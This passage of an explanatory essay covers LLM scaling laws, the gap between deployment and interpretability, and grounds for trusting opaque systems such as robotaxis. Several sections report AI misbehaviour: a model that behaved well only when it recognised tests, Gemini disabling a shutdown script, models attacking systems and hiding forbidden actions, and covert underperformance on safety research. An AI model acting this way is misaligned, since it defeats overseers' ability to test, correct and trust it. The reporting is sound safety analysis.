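Nobody can calculate a large language model's loss from first principles, but developers can forecast it by training smaller models and extrapolating. A common formula is

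L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of completed training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word correctly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data.

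With a = 0.34, increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the size term by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46, and leaves the data term unchanged. If the size term starts at 0.100, it falls to 0.046 with ten times the parameters and to 0.021 with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.054 and the second by only 0.025.

The formula can help developers decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer who doubles the parameters with the same compute has to halve the data. Suppose the size term is 0.10, the data term is 0.16 and b is 0.28. Doubling the parameters lowers the size term to 0.079, but halving the data raises the data term to 0.194. The total loss rises by 0.013, so the bigger model would be worse.

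Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to laws of physics, such as Kepler's, that people found by observation and explained only later. Proposed explanations include superposition and the number of independent ways in which the data vary, but none can reliably predict an exponent such as 0.34 from the data and the network's design.

### What the average leaves out

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all the tokens in a test text, and a new ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add raises the probability a model gives those answers from 10% to 90%. Its loss on each of them falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to show that the model has learned to add.

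Abilities can also improve with no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

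OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A company could stay within such a limit and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

### The acceleration of 2026

To support the proposal, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is ln 4, about 1.39.

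Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

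Under a standard scaling law, if a company multiplies its models' size and data by the same factor each year, loss should fall by less each year, as in the example where a drop of 0.054 was followed by one of 0.025.

The acceleration doesn't refute the law, though, because the law relates loss to model size and data for one way of training, not to time. OpenAI may have changed the size, the data and the training method. A poster on the forum LessWrong, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The earlier record fits this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anthropic's loss had kept falling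 before 2026, and its decline also seems to have sped up, but less clearly. That is roughly what one would expect if part of OpenAI's jump was catching up.

Some of the change could also come from how it was measured. The blog mentions a concern that the figures may not be adjusted for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they could make progress in the early years look slower than it was. The sample of held-out code was also small.

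Better methods are the other likely cause, and good evidence suggests that they can make a large difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At the slower rate, a training run would need an eighth as much computing power after two years. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

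Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes by combining recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In their small models, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured this with question-answering benchmarks because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss.

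If a new method makes every parameter as useful as ten old ones, the size term falls to 46% of its former value at every size. Only A changes, not the exponent. But some methods help more as training runs get bigger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves little computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. With a method like that, either the exponents change too or the simple formula no longer fits.

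The constants therefore apply only to a particular training method, and the law can't forecast what a better method will achieve. Results from models trained in different ways also can't confirm or refute the law, because anyone can explain away a surprise by saying that the constants changed. A fair test would fit the constants to small models and then predict the loss of a much larger one trained in the same way.

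Models' abilities did not improve in step with their loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at that time. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither Epoch's main capability index nor METR's showed a matching change. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which would affect benchmark scores but not pretraining loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

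### Is a theory worth pursuing?

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, while practitioners have mostly worked without one. Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error. They reply that the most interesting systems to study are recent, that other sciences took decades to develop, and that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. These are reasons for patience, but they don't show that researchers will find a theory. Some practical successes also owe little to theory, including scaling laws, which came from experiments.

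Sceptics also doubt that the solvable models have much to do with language models. A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, and a lazy network learns no features. Simon and colleagues admit that there is no general framework for networks that are nonlinear and also learn features. They expect useful "local theories" of particular parts of deep learning long before any theory of a whole language model. The rule for step sizes is a fair example of a local theory. Others say that a theory of data is missing. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs one, because no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data.

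A newer objection is that AI will work out how deep learning works before people do. Simon and colleagues think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory. This reply is less convincing since OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous problem in mathematics, as Techkoll reported in December 2026. Their stronger reply is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow, whether people or AI discover it.

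For safety, the main difficulty is that the theory predicts averages. Simon and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour needs its own study. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology. They hope learning mechanics can give mechanistic interpretability a firmer basis, for instance by showing when features correspond to directions in a network's activity. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the theory can predict little about an individual model. A perfect theory of average accuracy could have predicted how well D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks would do on ordinary photographs, but not which ones would do badly on pixelated pictures.

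## Why has understanding lagged behind deployment?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, nobody could explain in any detail how it arrived at an answer. Researchers had argued five years earlier about whether it was a problem that practice was so far ahead of understanding.

### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award for an older paper at the machine learning conference NIPS. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), the complaint was that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

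In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explain that by rigour they meant controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, not primarily theorems. They complain that experimenting in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. One of their examples is batch normalisation, which rescales neurons' outputs using averages over each batch of training examples. They admired how well it worked but didn't know why it did.

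In the speech, Rahimi also described how someone's training had broken after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and he presented this as a sign that gradient descent was unstable. A colleague later traced the failure to Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that divides each step by a figure based on a running average of past squared gradients. A setting of 0.999 means that each new squared gradient contributes 0.1% to the average. The software had rounded the setting to 1, so new gradients contributed nothing and the program ended up dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug, but they stood by other cases, in which adding up numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

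Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and have little reason to study a complicated one until it matters in practice. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, since the field had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well, because nobody could prove that their training would converge.

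In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up progress and said that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. His complaint was that experts described whole models instead of small building blocks, which made the models look like magic to newcomers. Both sides wanted more understanding, and Rahimi and Recht had said explicitly that they didn't want the field to slow down. The two sides still disagreed about whether the gap in understanding was a normal stage that would pass or the result of bad habits.

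### Steam engines and aspirin

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and physicists stated its main laws around 1850. But James Watt, LeCun's example of an engineer who came before the theory, also did the kind of simple experiment on one part of a machine that Rahimi wanted. In the 1760s, Watt measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used. Most of it was wasted on reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke, so he moved the cooling to a separate chamber.

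Theory sometimes comes before invention. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about two decades before anyone deliberately produced them, though LeCun is right that radio came before information theory.

James Watt knew what every valve in his steam engine was for, even though he couldn't have stated the second law of thermodynamics. Engineers lack that kind of knowledge about neural networks, so drugs are a closer comparison. When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, chemists knew exactly what the molecule was, much as engineers know a network's weights. But no one showed how aspirin works until 1971, when John Vane found that it blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins.

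These precedents make it less surprising that companies sell networks they can't explain. But the aspirin Vane studied was the same molecule Bayer had sold 72 years earlier, so his explanation still applied to the product. A language model may be obsolete within a year, so an explanation that takes longer may not apply to the models then in use.

### Performance sells without an explanation

A customer can try a translation program for an afternoon and decide whether it is worth the price. Knowing how the program works would add little to that decision, so a company that has to choose between improving its model and explaining it better will usually improve the model.

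There are exceptions. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, and other financial and safety-critical uses where a few mistakes could do great harm. The essay says Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. If the lack of a market is one cause of the lag, more research should follow where customers start paying for explanations. Goodfire's business is an early sign that some customers will pay for them.

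Few people work on the problem, even now. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, the branch that applies fairly simple tools to immediate safety problems. The interviewer Robert Wiblin puts the whole field of mechanistic interpretability at hundreds of people, up from a handful five years earlier. The field has grown fast, but it was tiny when companies were already building the first large language models.

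### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described another cause in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that, over the long run, general methods that can use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings beat programs based on what experts knew about speech.

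Suppose a team spends three years building expert knowledge into a program, which makes it as good as a plain program with four times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the plain program will have caught up by the time the team finishes, at no extra cost. It will then keep improving as computing gets cheaper, while the team will need new insights to improve its own program.

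Expert knowledge was often the part of a program that people could read. Stockfish's hand-written rules, for example, showed which concepts it used to evaluate a chess position. AlphaZero beat Stockfish without such rules, and researchers then had to train probes to find out which of those concepts its network contained.

Sutton's argument is about knowledge of chess or speech, though, and it doesn't show that knowledge of how networks learn is useless. The µP rule for choosing step sizes, for example, came from theory and saves computing power. Some successful networks also still use knowledge of the problem. Convolutional networks have a helpful assumption about images built in. The bitter lesson therefore explains why developers stopped building systems out of readable parts, but not why so few people studied the systems that replaced them.

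### What reviewers reward

Academic researchers often didn't fill the gap either, even though they don't have to sell anything. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, gave one reason in a news story reposted on MindBlog (2018): a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it shed light on how the software worked. The same year, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers that credited an improvement to a clever new design when it came from careful tuning.

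In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that the problem persists, and that most research either raises a benchmark score or proves a theorem about an idealised network. Suppose a team makes three changes to a model, which alter its accuracy by +3, −1 and +0.5 points. A leaderboard would show only the total gain of 2.5 points, not that one of the changes lowered accuracy. Teams often test changes separately, but Diaz-Rodriguez argues that these tests rarely start from a hypothesis, so later researchers can't build on the results. Reviewers also tend to treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which favours laboratories with a lot of computing power.

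Diaz-Rodriguez would rather have researchers state an idea, work out what it predicts about real networks and test the prediction with an experiment. Such an experiment can succeed without setting a performance record. For example, the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that an ordinary network will behave almost linearly early in training, more closely so if it is wider, and less so as its features change. Researchers tested this in 2019 and found the nearly linear behavior early in training.

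This argument is based on incentives, not on data about how many good papers reviewers reject. One counterexample is the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which was controlled, beat no benchmark, and won a best-paper award at a major conference in 2017. Benchmarks have also guided a great deal of real progress, as the new ImageNet test set showed. Conference reviewers have little influence over the companies that now build the leading models and can release them without publishing a paper, so research norms probably explain more about the lag in the 2010s than about the lag today.

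### Models change while people study them

If Cammarata is right that he and Olah misread their 2019 example of superposition in InceptionV1, the mistake lasted seven years, even though the network was small, public and no longer changing. Over the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-6.

The case of InceptionV1 shows that the problem is also hard in itself, because its weights were available and no company was rushing researchers to finish with it. Slow research falls further behind when the models keep changing. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models, roughly one every four months, and since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before.

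The amount to study has grown too. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times.

New models can also behave in ways that older methods of studying them weren't designed for. Much early research on language models was about how a network produced a single next word. Current models may write pages of reasoning, use other software and react to the results, so the cause of an action may be thousands of words earlier in the text.

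Some knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Most language models are still transformers, and researchers found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers much as Nanda's tiny network did. Cammarata reports finding similarly interpretable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. A general method can therefore still work on a new model, though the details of a particular circuit may change.

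### How the laboratories responded

Amodei's essay describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. The long-term aim is something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness in the safeguards. Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

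To gain time, Amodei recommended more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to work on interpretability. As evidence of progress, the essay cites an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But finding one planted fault is much easier than showing that a model has no others.

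In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by how little that approach had achieved, in their own work and other people's. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, but later decided that this measure was a poor guide to whether the method was useful. They also found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly.

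Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as a direction representing "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The result needs some caution because changing a model's activity can have side effects. Still, a very partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original 0% was unreliable.

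DeepMind's team now recommends trying the easiest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions were the cause. They fixed the problem without needing to look inside the network, by rewriting the prompt to make clear that shutting down took priority. After that, the model always complied.

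Critics think the team is giving up too much. A commenter on the Alignment Forum points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the research that survives will be whatever raises the score rather than what explains the model. This is close to Rahimi's original complaint, but directed at interpretability researchers.

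Nanda and colleagues' best answer is that a practical task can also test understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. The team also accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Its members disagree about how many, but they think too many already do, because that kind of work is more fun.

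Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

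DeepMind's team had stressed disappointing results, whereas Lindsey puts the need for help with current models first. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So making models more capable can make them harder to understand by the easiest method available. With 2027 only weeks away, Anthropic's team worried about losing ways to detect problems, which suggests that Amodei's goal was still some way off.

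### Could AI do the research?

At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 38 years of full-time work to study and describe all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. AI agents can do this work in parallel, and Tigges and colleagues showed that agents' descriptions can be good enough to predict when a neuron will respond.

Anthropic has also automated the task of explaining a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised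 a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported this. AI agents that could read such descriptions were better at investigating models with deliberately planted faults.

The training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, but not directly for being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first copy can make up thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. Researchers therefore still have to check important findings in some other way, which takes time.

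Automation has gone further in fixing faults than in explaining them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. It found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable. But a model can improve on a benchmark and still have the underlying fault, and a fix can work without anyone being able to explain why. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

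The lack of an agreed score for how well people understand a model is a serious obstacle to closing the gap, because AI agents make the fastest progress when a program can score their attempts. Capability research has plenty of such scores. Suppose a thorough study takes a year and a new model appears every four months, so each study ends three models out of date. If AI makes both the studies and the development of new models three times as fast, each study will still end three models out of date. Understanding will catch up only if AI speeds up the studies more than it speeds up development, or if developers wait.

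The agents might not do their best work, either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had covertly underperformed on safety research. A company that uses such a model to study other models would first have to find out whether it was performing to its full ability.

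## Can a system be relied on without being understood?

Researchers may keep explaining large networks only after companies have replaced them. A hospital or car company that doesn't want to wait for an explanation can choose a simpler model that people can understand, or look for good grounds to trust a large network without understanding it.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin favours interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm someone. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes these models, whose own calculations people can follow, from explanations of black boxes, which are separate accounts such as heat maps. An explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If a readable summary of a bank's network agrees with the network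 about 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the network's decisions on the other 10%, and even where the two agree, they may have used different information.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Rudin's group found a set of three rules that was about as accurate on records from a Florida county. The rules predict rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three previous offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. But COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so the result doesn't show that three rules can replace a deep network.

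Rudin also gives a general argument that readable models need not be less accurate. Many different models often do about equally well on the same data, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure.

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. In the records, patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors had given them intensive care. A model made of readable rules revealed this pattern. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have led hospitals to send people with asthma home. Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on that network, helped build a model that adds up a separate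 curve for each risk factor, along with terms for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models, and doctors could find the asthma term and correct it.

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and complain that most people don't try to build an alternative. They mention that during California's 2018 wildfires, Google replaced the government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

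Their doubt is less convincing for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with patches of training photographs. A user can see which patches matched, and might notice if one showed only the background. But an ordinary convolutional network still computes the similarity, and the user can't see why two patches were scored as alike.

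No readable model writes or translates nearly as well as a large language model. A court or a bank could still use a language model to extract facts from documents, have a person check them, and then apply a readable rule to make the decision. Driving software can also include readable rules, such as a speed limit, but it needs a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

### Treatments nobody understands

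The philosopher Alex John London objects to making explanations a general requirement in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes an older ideal, in which an expert system would justify its advice by citing causes and medical principles. Doctors often can't meet that standard. They prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed it worked, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London therefore wants developers to show that a system is accurate at a specific task, and thinks insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a better diagnosis.

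Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting a plausible explanation. In the 1990s, many women with breast cancer received extremely high doses of chemotherapy followed by transplants of bone marrow or blood stem cells. Doctors reasoned that higher doses would kill more of the cancer. Randomised trials later found little or no improvement in survival, and the treatment killed some patients.

But the comparison with drugs has limits. A lithium tablet has the same active ingredient in every hospital, whereas a pneumonia network can depend on the scanners and patients at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Drug trials also usually measure whether patients get better, while many tests of medical networks only measure how often the network agrees with a doctor's label. London's argument supports using an opaque network after a good trial, but not after a high test score alone.

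Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a system's advice. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque program is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow its advice in only 50% of cases. A readable program is right 88% of the time, and doctors follow its advice in 90% of cases. If doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, they will be right 85% of the time with the opaque program and 87.2% with the readable one. Different numbers could easily favour the opaque program, and a convincing explanation can also lead doctors to accept bad advice.

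### What counts as a track record?

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose a general answer, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It adapts process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can justifiably believe a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. Durán and Formanek write mainly about computer simulations, and argue that someone can gain knowledge from a simulation without being able to follow every step.

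They give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. First, programmers can check that the code solves the equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Second, researchers can test whether the results hold when the assumptions change. The third source is the history of success and failure with similar methods, and the fourth is expert judgement.

Like a simulation, a network that reads X-rays can be checked against outside evidence, including tests at other hospitals and review by radiologists. But a simulation usually starts from equations that scientists already have reason to believe, while nobody wrote the rule that the network follows. Confidence in the network's results therefore depends more heavily on the outside tests.

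Language models also raise the generality problem, an old objection to reliabilism. The process that produces an answer can be described broadly or narrowly, as "a language model answering questions", "a language model answering medical questions" or "a language model answering questions about rare drug interactions". Suppose the model is right about 95% of common medical questions and 40% of questions about rare interactions, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 93.9%, but a patient with a question about a rare interaction should care about the 40%. A track record has to cover a sufficiently narrow kind of task, which is hard to achieve for chatbots because users ask them about almost everything.

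### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a system fails each independent trial with probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, n trials without a failure are evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 correct diagnoses in a row, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%.

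Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

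Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers need to observe about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. The table applies their formulas to deaths and to less serious outcomes.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure the same rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
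| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The safer a car is, the longer it takes to measure its safety. The same is true of software. To rule out a harmful action that happens more than once in a million tasks, testers need to observe about three million independent tasks in which it never happens.

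### Waymo's record

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but the calculation also requires zero deaths and a comparable mix of roads. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes reliably, and it reports them only as part of a category for crashes causing serious injury or worse.

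In that category, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The company calculated these figures itself, but it used published methods and crash reports that US rules require. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main result. IIHS is funded by insurers, and its study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.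 Its overall rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's cars are therefore strong evidence that a system containing deep networks can be reliable without anyone fully understanding those networks. But the record reflects the whole system, including the maps, the sensors and the staff who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. It also covers a limited range of conditions, since the comparison leaves out freeways and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

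### When a good record stops counting

The calculation holds only if past trials are a fair sample of future use. A million safe miles in Phoenix are weak evidence that a car will be safe on an icy road in Minneapolis. People can also deliberately choose situations that make a system fail. KataGo had an excellent record against ordinary opponents but lost to one trained to attack its weakness.

Updates cause a related problem, because strictly speaking the record applies only to the old version. Waymo's total combines many software releases. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show at the 95% confidence level that it was no worse. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence fairly soon, but only after putting the release on the road.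 Before then it relies on a "safety case", a structured argument supported by simulations and other tests. In one study, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without any machine learning. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers found by measuring emissions on the road.

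Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did so before its rate of misaligned behaviour was measured at 0%. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and badly in 1% of real tasks, the 3/n bound will keep falling as developers add recognisable tests, eventually below the 1% failure rate in real use. Developers can make tests more realistic or try to suppress the recognition, but they then have to show that they have succeeded. Some understanding of the network's internal activity then becomes part of the evidence for reliability.

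### Knowing when to ask for help

An unreliable system can still be useful if it indicates which of its answers are doubtful. A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A hospital could then accept the confident answers and send the others to a doctor.

In 2017, Chuan Guo and others found that modern image networks tended to give their answers probabilities that were too high, and that a simple correction usually helped a lot. A network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The correction divides every score by the same number before the conversion. Developers choose the number that works best on held-out examples. If the scores for "sick" and "healthy" are 4 and 0, the usual formula gives "sick" a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores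 by 2 lowers this to 88%. The correction doesn't change which class ranks first.

Conformal prediction, another method, gives a list of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum probability that the correct one is included. Suppose a hospital has 99 diagnosed cases that it didn't use for training. For each, it records how improbable the network rated the correct diagnosis. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cut-off. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose number is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source, its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so the list will include it at least 90% of the time.

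This guarantee holds for any network, however opaque, but only on average across patients, so the list could nearly always be right for common diseases and usually wrong for a rare one. Both methods also depend on held-out cases that resemble the new ones. In a 2019 comparison, Yaniv Ovadia and others found that calibration generally got worse as test images became more degraded, although averaging the predictions of several networks helped. An attacker can also make a network give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Confidence scores are therefore useful for ordinary doubtful cases but less reliable for unfamiliar ones, where people most need a warning.

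### Proofs about networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in some range. It can rule out failures that testing would probably miss. The three-neuron network for "one but not both" is small enough to show how this works.

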